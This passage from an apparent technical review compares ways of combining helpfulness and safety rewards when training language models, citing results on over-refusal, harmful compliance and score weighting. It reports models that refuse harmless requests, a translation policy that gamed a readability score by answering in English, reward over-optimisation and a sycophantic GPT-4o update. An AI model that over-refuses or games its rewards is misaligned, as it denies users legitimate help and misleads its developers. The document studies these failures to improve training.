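Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often underperform the specialists, and that the loss is severe on dangerous requests. But the XSTest results show that the specialists had learned little about when to refuse. The harmlessness model scored refusals higher than answers almost everywhere, while the helpfulness model did the reverse. If we average the two XSTest rows, both specialists score about 52%, close to guessing, and the mixed model scores 75%. For a developer who counts over-refusal as well as harmful compliance, the mixed model is the best of the three on this test.

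Their interpretation of the LLMBar result is also open to question. They think harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to answers that are only superficially helpful. But the same model gets ordinary instructions wrong 84% of the time, so it may simply give lower scores to whatever looks helpful. That would produce the right choice when the helpful-looking answer is the bad one.

To summarise the losses, they defined retention. Let C_H, C_S and C_HS be the sets of test items that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models get right. Then

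retention = |C_HS ∩ (C_H ∪ C_S)| / |C_H ∪ C_S|

Of the items that at least one specialist solved, the mixed model also solved an average of 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Its highest shares were 96% on the hard AlpacaEval set and 87% on offensive requests. Its lowest included 24% on two adversarial LLMBar sets and 33% on Do Not Answer, a set of requests that an assistant should refuse.

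A mixed model that guessed at random would have a retention of about 0.5 on tests with two responses and 0.25 on tests with four. The averages combine tests with different numbers of responses, so 0.57 does not mean that 57% of what the specialists learned survived. On the LLMBar sets, which have two responses, 0.24 is well below chance, so the mixed model consistently chose the wrong answer. Full retention is also hard to reach when the specialists take opposite sides. On XSTest, one or the other is right about nearly every prompt, so a mixed model would need almost perfect accuracy to retain everything.

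### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmlessness model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the helpfulness model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

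The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, compared with 30% when neurons were selected at random within each layer. In the mixed model, zeroing the shared neurons reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the neurons that belonged to only one set reduced it by at most about 1 point. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the other two, which could explain some of this difference but probably not a tenfold one.

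The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from one specialist and then from the other. A test scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, which suggests that the two objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways. The average on helpfulness tasks was only −0.04, so almost all the evidence for a conflict comes from the harmlessness tasks.

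### Does the interference fade with size?

Tanwar and Atanasova's largest model has about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest in 2022, and their results suggest that size matters. On held-out comparisons, the mixed SmolLM2 model scored below the average of its two specialists by 6.1 points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 at 360 million and 1.0 at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 showed no such trend, with shortfalls of 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from small to large, though results for the largest varied a lot between seeds.

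A reward model that falls only slightly short on average can fall far short on safety. On dangerous requests, the mixed SmolLM2 model scored the refusal higher 15% of the time at the smallest size, 36% at the middle size and 69% at the largest. The largest harmlessness specialist did so almost 100% of the time.

Results from larger models suggest that size alone does not guarantee a balanced scorer. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained single-score reward models with 8 billion parameters on 70,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's. The scorer that started from an ordinary language model was right on 99% of the XSTest prompts that should be refused but only 14% of those that should be answered. The one that started from Skywork, an existing reward model of the same size, was right on 100% and 60%, so prior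 training made a large difference at a fixed size. They did not train separate helpfulness and harmlessness scorers, so their results don't show whether the gap that Tanwar and Atanasova measured disappears at 8 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues' results make it likely that the gap shrinks, at least on average accuracy.

### Separate scores, weighed afterwards

A developer who wants to multiply scores or set a minimum safety score needs a separate score for each objective. One network can produce them all through several outputs, called heads. Separate scores make the trade-off between objectives visible, but the objectives may still interfere with each other because the heads share most of their neurons.

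Li and colleagues' method, ENCORE, uses ten heads, one for each of ten safety rules such as avoiding discrimination. A larger language model first rated every response from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the heads learned to reproduce the ratings. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of responses that received a given rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences: across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

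w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σ exp(−H_j/τ)

where the sum runs over all the rules and τ controls how strongly entropy counts. With the default τ = 2, two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 would get weights of 62% and 38%.

The theoretical argument for giving high-entropy rules less weight is weaker than the correlation. Li and colleagues prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule that rates good and bad responses alike, and they treat high-entropy rules as if they did this. But a rule whose ratings are spread evenly has high entropy and could still rank every pair correctly. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and so get the largest weight, even though it could not tell good responses from bad ones. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice.

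Prompt-dependent weights are the alternative. ArmoRM, which *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced, has 19 heads for different qualities. Its developers took an 8-billion-parameter reward model, froze it, and trained one linear layer on top to predict the 19 ratings. A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and sets the weights, so the total is

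R(x, y) = Σ g_k(x) r_k(x, y)

where r_k is the score from head k and g_k(x) is its weight for prompt x. This can solve the earlier problem of the nurse and the false rumour, in which no single safety weight gave the right response to both requests. The gate could set the weight at 1 for the nurse's question and 3 for the rumour. It could also make the opposite mistake if a user disguised a harmful request as a harmless one, because the weight depends on how the prompt reads.

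ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall on RewardBench and 92.2 on the benchmark's safety section. *reward-lens* (2026) compared ArmoRM's internals with those of a single-score Skywork model. The difference between the better and worse response emerged in earlier layers in ArmoRM, and at more variable depths. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether separate heads reduce interference.

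Li and colleagues tested the weighting more fairly by applying several schemes, including a gate like ArmoRM's, to the same ten heads. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests.

| Method | Do Not Answer | XSTest prompts to answer | All five safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, starting from Skywork | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
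| Ten heads, prompt-dependent weights | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten heads, entropy weights (ENCORE) | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

Separate heads did better than the single score mainly because they penalised harmless answers less often. The heads also learned from a large model's detailed ratings, while the single score learned only which response people preferred, so the richer data may explain some of the improvement. The choice of weights mattered less. Over the 740 prompts in the five tests, the gate made about four more correct choices than equal weights did, and ENCORE made about 22 more, 17 of them on Do Not Answer. All ten heads measure safety, so the experiment doesn't show how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

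### From accuracy to a safe assistant

A reward model's accuracy on comparisons helps predict which way training will push a policy. When a helpfulness model scores the harmful response higher on nearly every dangerous request, training on it should make harmful compliance more common, as happened with Anthropic's policies. A reward model that is right on only 6% of the harmless XSTest prompts will push a policy towards over-refusal.

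A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly it will affect a policy, because accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, while the effect of training depends on the size of the gap. Tanwar and Atanasova found that even when their mixed models chose correctly, the scores were closer to zero than the specialist models' scores. A policy trained on a mixed model might therefore receive a weaker push towards safety than the model's accuracy suggests, but the researchers did not train any policies to check this.

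The comparisons also come from responses that existed before training, but the policy then produces new ones. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model the policies were trained against gave higher scores than the other. When crowdworkers compared successive versions of the final policies, the improvement was significantly smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of this gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the test prompts. The reward model's accuracy also fell as the responses improved, from 74% on the earliest data to 67% on responses from policies already trained with RLHF.

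A reward model with high average accuracy can still make the errors that matter most for safety. Bai and colleagues' reward model was right on 86% of a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but its most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, it scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections with false numbers far above an admission of ignorance. Over-optimisation can make such errors more common. Even a reward model that is right on 98% of dangerous requests scores the harmful answer higher on the other 2%, and users with bad intentions will look for those requests.

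## Training-algorithm studies: why the stated weights differ from the effective ones

Giving separate helpfulness and safety scores equal weights does not give them equal influence. Multiplying every safety score by ten has the same effect on a weighted sum as multiplying the safety weight by ten, and fitting reward models does not put their scores on a common scale. Several research groups have measured how far a score's effective weight can differ from its stated weight and have proposed corrections. Most of them worked on translation, mathematics or tool use and did not measure safety.

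### Scores without a common unit

The arbitrary zero of Bradley-Terry scores does no harm in a weighted sum, because any shift is the same for every response to a prompt, but the size of the gaps between scores affects how much each reward counts. A gap measures how predictably labellers prefer one response to another, not how much better that response is. If labellers nearly always agree on which answer is more harmful but often disagree on which is more helpful, the safety scores will be further apart and will count for more at equal weights. Longer training can also widen the gaps, because once the reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, enlarging every score still reduces the training loss without changing any ranking.

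*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model can identify good responses as long as it ranks them in the correct order. This holds for a single score but not for a sum, because stretching one score can change which response has the highest total, even when that score's own ranking stays the same.

Wang and colleagues show how large gaps between responses' scores can distort training even when there is only one kind of score. Suppose two responses beat an already good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would barely notice the difference, but training on the raw score with β = 1 multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by about ten. With their transformed score, the factor is 1.01. Their experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness measured a form of safety, but it tested a change to the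 scores, not to the training algorithm.

### How GRPO weighs the scores

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in place of PPO. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The developer's formula gives each response a total T = Σ wₖrₖ, where rₖ is score k and wₖ its weight.
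3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, A.
4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a cap on each change and usually a KL penalty.

Subtracting the average in step 3 removes any constant that the reward model adds for a given prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all the totals by the same factor, so it doesn't correct for one score having a wider spread than another.

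Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly the advantage follows each score in a large group. With weights included, their result is

Corr(rₖ, A) = [wₖσₖ² + Σ wⱼ Cov(rₖ, rⱼ)] / (σₖ σ_T)

where the sum runs over the other scores, σₖ is the standard deviation of score k among the responses and σ_T is that of the total. If the scores are independent, the covariances vanish and this becomes

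Corr(rₖ, A) = wₖσₖ / σ_T

Suppose helpfulness and safety have equal weights, but helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and safety scores have one of 0.2. The total then has a standard deviation of √(4 + 0.04), or about 2.01, so the advantage has a correlation of about 0.995 with helpfulness and 0.10 with safety. A policy trained on this total is close to one trained on helpfulness alone, even though the developer weighted the two equally. To give the scores equal influence, the developer would have to weight safety ten times as heavily as helpfulness.

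The result is worse when the two scores conflict. The numerator of the general formula is the covariance rule's rate of change for a weighted sum, so a negative value means that training lowers safety. If helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.5, with the same spreads as before, their covariance is −0.2, while the variance of safety is only 0.04. The advantage then correlates at −0.42 with safety, and training makes the policy less safe even though half the stated weight is on safety.

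Effective weights can change even when the stated weights stay the same. Adding a third independent score with a standard deviation of 2 lowers helpfulness's correlation with the advantage from 0.995 to 0.71 and safety's from 0.10 to 0.07. OpenAI partly blamed this kind of dilution for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A score's influence also depends on how much it varies among the policy's current responses. As the policy becomes more uniformly safe, safety scores vary less and have less influence on further training.

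### Normalising each score before adding

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises every score separately within the group and only then adds them:

A = Σ (rₖ − meanₖ) / σₖ

If two scores have correlation ρ, the advantage has the same correlation with each, √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 for independent scores. In the conflicting example it is 0.5, so training would now raise safety instead of lowering it. Multiplying a score by any positive number no longer has an effect.

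MO-GRPO was first tested on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 50 options. Each option had a true value and three scores, which equalled that value plus random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. A tenth of the noisiest score was then subtracted from the middle one to create a conflict. GRPO failed to improve the two less noisy scores or improved them slowly, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The noisiest score dominated GRPO although it was the least informative, which shows that a score's wide spread can come from noise as well as from real differences between responses.

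In translation, the two scores were accuracy, measured by the BLEURT metric, and readability. For Japanese, the readability scores were 2 to 3.5 times as spread out as the accuracy scores. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model translating English into Japanese. The last column shows how each model's translations compared with the starting model's, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

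| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English, which scored 0.99 on the readability formula. When the target language was Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% with MO-GRPO. The effect varied between models. With two other small models, GRPO still beat the starting model, though by less than MO-GRPO did, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no clear trade-off.

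A simpler fix, adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language, worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added this penalty to GRPO, its share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33% to 71.5%, compared with 74% for MO-GRPO. So normalisation helps most when the developer has not noticed what the policy is exploiting.

Their test on general instructions was less encouraging. It combined a reward model that favours long answers with a score for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Llama model's reward score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, ending at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important objectives conflict, but it also means that training achieved very little and left the policy only about as safe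 as its starting model.

### GDPO and the problem of easy rewards

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identified a different fault in GRPO. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn one point for each of two objectives. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71 if the second response earns both points, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between meeting one objective and meeting both.

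Their method also normalises each score within the group, which gives advantages of ±0.71 in the one-point case and ±1.41 in the two-point case. It then multiplies the normalised scores by the developer's weights, adds the results, and normalises the totals over the whole batch of prompts so that they do not grow with the number of objectives. Some training runs failed without this last step.

The tool-use experiment rewarded correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the right format 80.7% of the time after GDPO and 76.3% after GRPO, with accuracy of 32.8% and 30.2%. Simply leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave a correct format 0% of the time. The competition mathematics experiment rewarded right answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. A small DeepSeek model solved 29.8% of the AIME problems before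 training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Responses exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time after GDPO and 10.8% after GRPO. These tests measure neglect of one objective, not harm.

Liu and colleagues' most useful result for developers of assistants is that lowering a reward's weight may have little effect when that reward is easy to earn. Normalisation equalises the spread of the scores, but some can still be easier to earn than others. Staying short is much easier than solving hard problems, and under either method the model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. When Liu and colleagues reduced the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 on a larger model, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence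 to the limit.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that refusing a request is also easy to learn. By analogy, a developer who halves the safety weight to reduce over-refusal may see little change, then a sudden change when the weight is lowered further. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of long responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this condition, reducing the length weight steadily loosened the limit. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar condition to train a model with GDPO to turn music files into readable code. Programs that failed to run got a penalty on both accuracy and readability.

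An assistant's developer could likewise reward helpfulness only when an answer's safety score is at least 0.5. If safety has weight w, then on the risky request from the earlier sections, the full harmful answer A gets 0, the refusal B gets 0.1 + w, and the partial answer C gets 0.4 + 0.55w. C gets the highest reward for any w below 0.67, whereas no ordinary weighted sum could rank C first.

### What normalising does to a safety score

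Suppose a safety classifier gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to an unsafe one, and one response in a group of eight is unsafe. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the unsafe response gets a normalised score of about −2.65 and each safe one gets +0.38. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation differently, which gives −2.47.) If the raw helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and are independent of safety, ordinary GRPO with equal weights would subtract only about 0.43 from the unsafe response's advantage. Normalising the safety score separately therefore makes the penalty about six times as large.

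If all eight responses get the same safety score, the safety term is zero for all of them. This is reasonable when all eight are safe, but when all eight are harmful, training also gets no signal that anything is wrong. Ordinary GRPO has the same problem because it too subtracts the group's average. Rare failures are a related problem, because if one response in a thousand is unsafe, fewer than 1% of groups will contain one.

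When safety scores are continuous, normalisation can make trivial differences count as much as serious ones. It divides each score by its standard deviation σₖ within the group of responses to a prompt, so score k has an effective weight of wₖ/σₖ for that prompt. If seven responses score 1.00 for safety and one scores 0.99, the last one's normalised score is −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

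In the harmless-question example from the theory sections, the full answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.99 for safety, the refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0, and the partial answer scores 0.4 and 1.0. An equally weighted sum of these scores favours the full answer, at 1.99, over the partial answer, at 1.40. If the group contains one of each, the sums of the normalised scores are −0.08 for the full answer, −0.36 for the refusal and +0.44 for the partial answer. Training would then push the policy towards the less helpful partial answer to avoid a safety loss of 0.01.

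A developer could avoid this by measuring each score's spread once, over many prompts, and dividing by that fixed number. Ichihara and colleagues tried this with statistics from earlier translation data. Fixed scaling also stopped the model from exploiting the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, but warned that fixed statistics could make training unstable because averages and spreads differ between kinds of text. They also noted that equal weights after normalisation may be wrong when objectives differ in priority, such as safety and style. GDPO addresses this with explicit weights, which the developer still has to choose.

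### Scores that stop working at different times

Even well-chosen weights may be right only for a training run of a certain length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied over-optimisation with a single learned reward. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied it with a reward that combines several scores.

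"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" trained GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers judged quality by a mixture of other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained on either score alone without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell. They called the score at which quality peaked the proxy point. They suspected that correlation between the two scores would affect where these points lie, so they used the same runs to estimate quality for each combination of scores. The best combination differed from the two proxy points they had found separately.

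Fixed weights determine how quickly each score rises, so weights that bring both scores near their proxy points at the end of a planned run will carry them past those points if the run continues. Developers often stop training early to guard against over-optimisation, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes indicators they can use to decide when to stop. But a single stopping time can't suit both scores if they fail at different times.

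Moskovitz and colleagues instead gave each score a target, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, and trained the policy to reach both targets while staying as close as possible to the starting model. They adjusted the weights during training with multipliers, but let these become negative. If a score rises above its target, its weight falls below zero and training pushes the score back down.

They compared this method with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the targets. The constrained method produced higher-quality output, as did a version that treated the targets as minimums. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each score at its target, did less well, probably because its training was unstable. When they trained three times as long as planned, the constrained method held up better than the fixed weights. Targets 10%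 higher or lower gave worse results, so the method depends on finding the right ones. They also developed a way to search for targets within a single run, which greatly reduced the computation needed.

The experiment shows that fixed weights can go wrong, but not how often they do. Moskovitz and colleagues deliberately chose a quality measure that would fall if either score were optimised too far, and they used no human ratings and no measure of safety. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a learned reward model, but with only one score.

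To apply the idea to an assistant, a developer would need a trustworthy measure of quality during training, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. For helpfulness, the developer can pause training and ask people to compare responses. Safety is harder to check this way because the failures that matter may be too rare to appear in the sample.

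## Controlled comparisons of assistants trained for both helpfulness and safety

To test which reward rule makes an assistant safer, researchers would ideally train assistants with the same starting model, prompts and scores, change only how the scores are combined, and count harmful answers and over-refusals separately. The Safe RLHF experiments of 2023 came close to this for fixed weights, but their main results did not include an over-refusal rate. Later experiments at OpenAI and elsewhere measured over-refusal or the severity of harm, but changed several parts of training at once.

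### Seven fixed weights and a multiplier

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA. Crowdworkers judged about half of its answers to the test prompts harmful. Labellers marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. In the first round, the predictions of the helpfulness reward model R matched the labellers' judgments on 78% of test comparisons, and those of the cost model C matched on 74%.

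To test fixed weighted sums, they trained policies on

R − νC

with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Safe RLHF instead adjusted the weight on the cost during training with a multiplier. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced policies, but these still improved less than Safe RLHF's did. The useful weights therefore lay somewhere between 0.5 and 5, and the researchers tried only two values in that range.

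The advantage over weights of 1 and 2 is surprising, because in theory constrained training with a multiplier has the same optimum as training with the right fixed weight. If the fixed-weight policies had reached their optimum, another policy could have beaten them on both average scores only by moving further from the starting model. Safe RLHF's policy may have done that. It may also have learned more effectively because its weight changed during training, leaving more of training for helpfulness once the policy met the safety limit. GPT-4's judgements may also have differed from the scores that training maximised. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

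The multiplier method also needs tuning. The developer has to choose a safety limit and a step size, and Li and colleagues found that large steps can make the method unstable. Dai and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that badly chosen fixed weights do harm, but weaker evidence that an adaptive weight beats a well-chosen fixed one. They were testing their own method on one small model, and GPT-4 was the only judge of this comparison.

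### One overall preference or two separate ones

Dai and colleagues also tested the simplest way to combine objectives, which is to let labellers do it. They asked labellers for a single overall preference between responses from the first round, then trained a policy on those preferences with PPO. This is a dominant reward of the broad kind, where each labeller decides how much safety counts.

Labellers agreed with one another on 61.65% of these overall judgements, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

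The policy trained on overall preferences became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than Safe RLHF's. One likely reason is that the labels fixed how much helpfulness counted against harmlessness, and nobody could change that balance without relabelling. However, the two policies also differed in the number of scoring models and the use of a multiplier, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from the labels.

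In another test, Safe RLHF replaced its cost model with the output of a safety classifier, and harmlessness again improved much less. But two years later, a classifier-based cost model helped Pandit and colleagues produce a safer assistant than Safe RLHF. They had trained the classifier on 2,500 labelled examples that included harmless answers with alarming words, such as "ethical hacking" in a lesson. The choice of training examples may therefore matter more than whether the score comes from comparisons or from labels.

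### From 53% to 2.45% harmful

The best-known Safe RLHF result comes from three successive rounds of training. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Helpfulness also improved. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from human judges' pairwise comparisons of the models, and the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. At those ratings, judges would be expected to prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness.

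These figures show that training on both objectives can work very well, but they aren't a comparison of reward rules. Each round used new preference comparisons and new scoring models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts and added the successful ones to its training data. Dai and colleagues did not put a fixed-weight policy through the same three rounds, so we don't know how far its rate of harmful responses would have fallen.

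The rate also depends on the prompts. When Pandit and colleagues had people judge Safe RLHF's answers to XSTest, the model responded appropriately to 221 of the 250 harmless prompts and refused 179 of the 200 unsafe ones, so it mishandled about 12% of the harmless prompts and 10% of the unsafe ones. Their own assistant did slightly better on the harmless prompts (225) and clearly better on the unsafe ones (191).

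### Adding rules to a helpfulness score

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, compared three rewards for OpenAI assistants, the largest about the size of GPT-4. The first was a helpfulness reward model trained on comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. For the second, human annotators rated responses to safety-related prompts, and the researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness and safety comparisons together. The third, which they were proposing, was a weighted sum:

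R = R_help + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here R_help is the score from the helpfulness-only reward model. Most of the features φᵢ are probabilities that a statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology", "judges the user" or "complies with the request". Another language model, the grader, estimates these probabilities.

The rules depend on the type of request. The assistant should refuse requests for criminal advice briefly, refuse requests about self-harm sympathetically, and answer harmless questions. The reward system therefore penalises needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. This avoids the problem of the nurse and the false rumour, where no single safety weight suited both requests, but only if the developer sorts requests into the right types.

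To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a lecturing tone, and one harmful answer. Because they had asked for each kind of response, they knew the correct order in advance. They then chose the weights that minimise the average of

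max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

This loss is zero only when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. R includes the helpfulness score, so if the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer much higher than a safe one, fitting makes the rule weights large enough to outweigh the difference. This addresses a problem with many weighted sums, in which equal weights don't give the scores equal influence because their spreads differ. After fitting, the weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Each type of request has 18 to 23 features, and the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

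Researchers on the team then judged responses from the three assistants without knowing which model had written each one. The last column of the table comes from a separate, automatically graded test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 | Safe responses to unsafe WildChat prompts |
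|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 |
| One reward model with human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 |

### Why helpfulness alone beat human safety data

The helpfulness-only assistant has a better F1 score than the assistant trained on human safety data, even though it was trained without any safety data. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, 2ab/(a + b), which counts a percentage point of over-refusal the same as a percentage point of disallowed content. The assistant trained on human safety data lost 15.3 points through over-refusal, while the helpfulness-only assistant lost 6.4 points through unsafe answers.

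The safety column also makes the helpfulness-only assistant look safer than it was, because the researchers define it over all responses, and 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless. An unsafe rate of 6.4% is about 22 answers. If nearly all of them were replies to the 70 dangerous requests, the assistant failed on roughly three in ten of those requests. This estimate is consistent with the WildChat test, where 31% of the assistant's answers were unsafe.

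If we recalculate F1 with the WildChat safety figures, helpfulness alone falls to 81, human safety data stays at 92, and helpfulness plus rules scores 97. The weighted sum still ranks first, but human safety data now ranks above helpfulness alone.

A developer who cares mainly about harmful compliance might still choose the reward model with human safety data. The assistant trained with it gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time on WildChat, compared with 4% for the assistant trained with rules. When graded by Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, the rates were 1.2% and 4.8%. The size of the gap depends on the grader, but the assistant trained with human safety data had the lower rate under both.

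### Where the over-refusal came from

Mu and colleagues traced the over-refusal to the comparison data. Their first assistant trained on human safety data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. They had asked annotators for varied responses without specifying how often to include a refusal that deserved a low rating. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although safety comparisons made up only 1% of that data, they made refusals score almost as well as helpful answers. The researchers then included a badly rated refusal for every harmless prompt and trained again. The table shows the corrected version.

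The implicit weights of this single broad reward had gone wrong, and nobody noticed until training was over. Adding rules to the over-cautious reward model largely corrected it. In a smaller assistant, the share of harmless requests that it did not refuse rose from 75.3% to 91.7%, while the share of responses without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. (The appendix that lists these figures appears to have two column headings the wrong way round. The reading here follows the description in the main text.)

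One of the few tests of how much the size of a fixed weight matters used the same smaller assistant. The researchers set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, with values from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them all by ten.

| Rule weights | Without disallowed content (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | Refusals in the ideal style (%) |
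|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Fitted to data | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |

A tenfold change in the weights moved safety and over-refusal by less than three points each. The three-answer example from the theory sections was far more sensitive to the weight. Safety and over-refusal probably changed little because these rules reward answering harmless requests as well as refusing dangerous ones, so larger weights strengthen both. Style changed much more, perhaps because the helpfulness score had outweighed the smaller penalties for a clumsy refusal.

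The assistants differed in more than their rewards. The one trained with rules had also learned from ideal responses before reinforcement learning, and its training prompts included unsafe requests. To separate these influences, the researchers trained another assistant on the ideal responses and then on the helpfulness score alone. It was moderately safer than the ordinary helpfulness-only assistant, but not as safe as the one trained with rules. Using the rules without the ideal responses gave good safety but more over-refusal. The safety term in the reward therefore improved safety beyond what the ideal responses achieved.

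The grader also affects the results. The largest grader judged 94% of statements correctly on a set the researchers had labelled by hand, while the smallest judged only 44% correctly. Assistants trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones but refused more harmless requests, so a developer who saw only the safety figures would not notice that the grader was poor.

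Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness score alone raised the smaller assistant's share of responses without disallowed content from 71% to 85%, although the helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests. The researchers suspect that the data rewarded politeness and that polite responses tend to be safer. In terms of the covariance rule, helpfulness and safety were positively related among this model's responses. However, the assistant still produced disallowed content in 15% of its responses on this test, which is too often for it to be considered safe.

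### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

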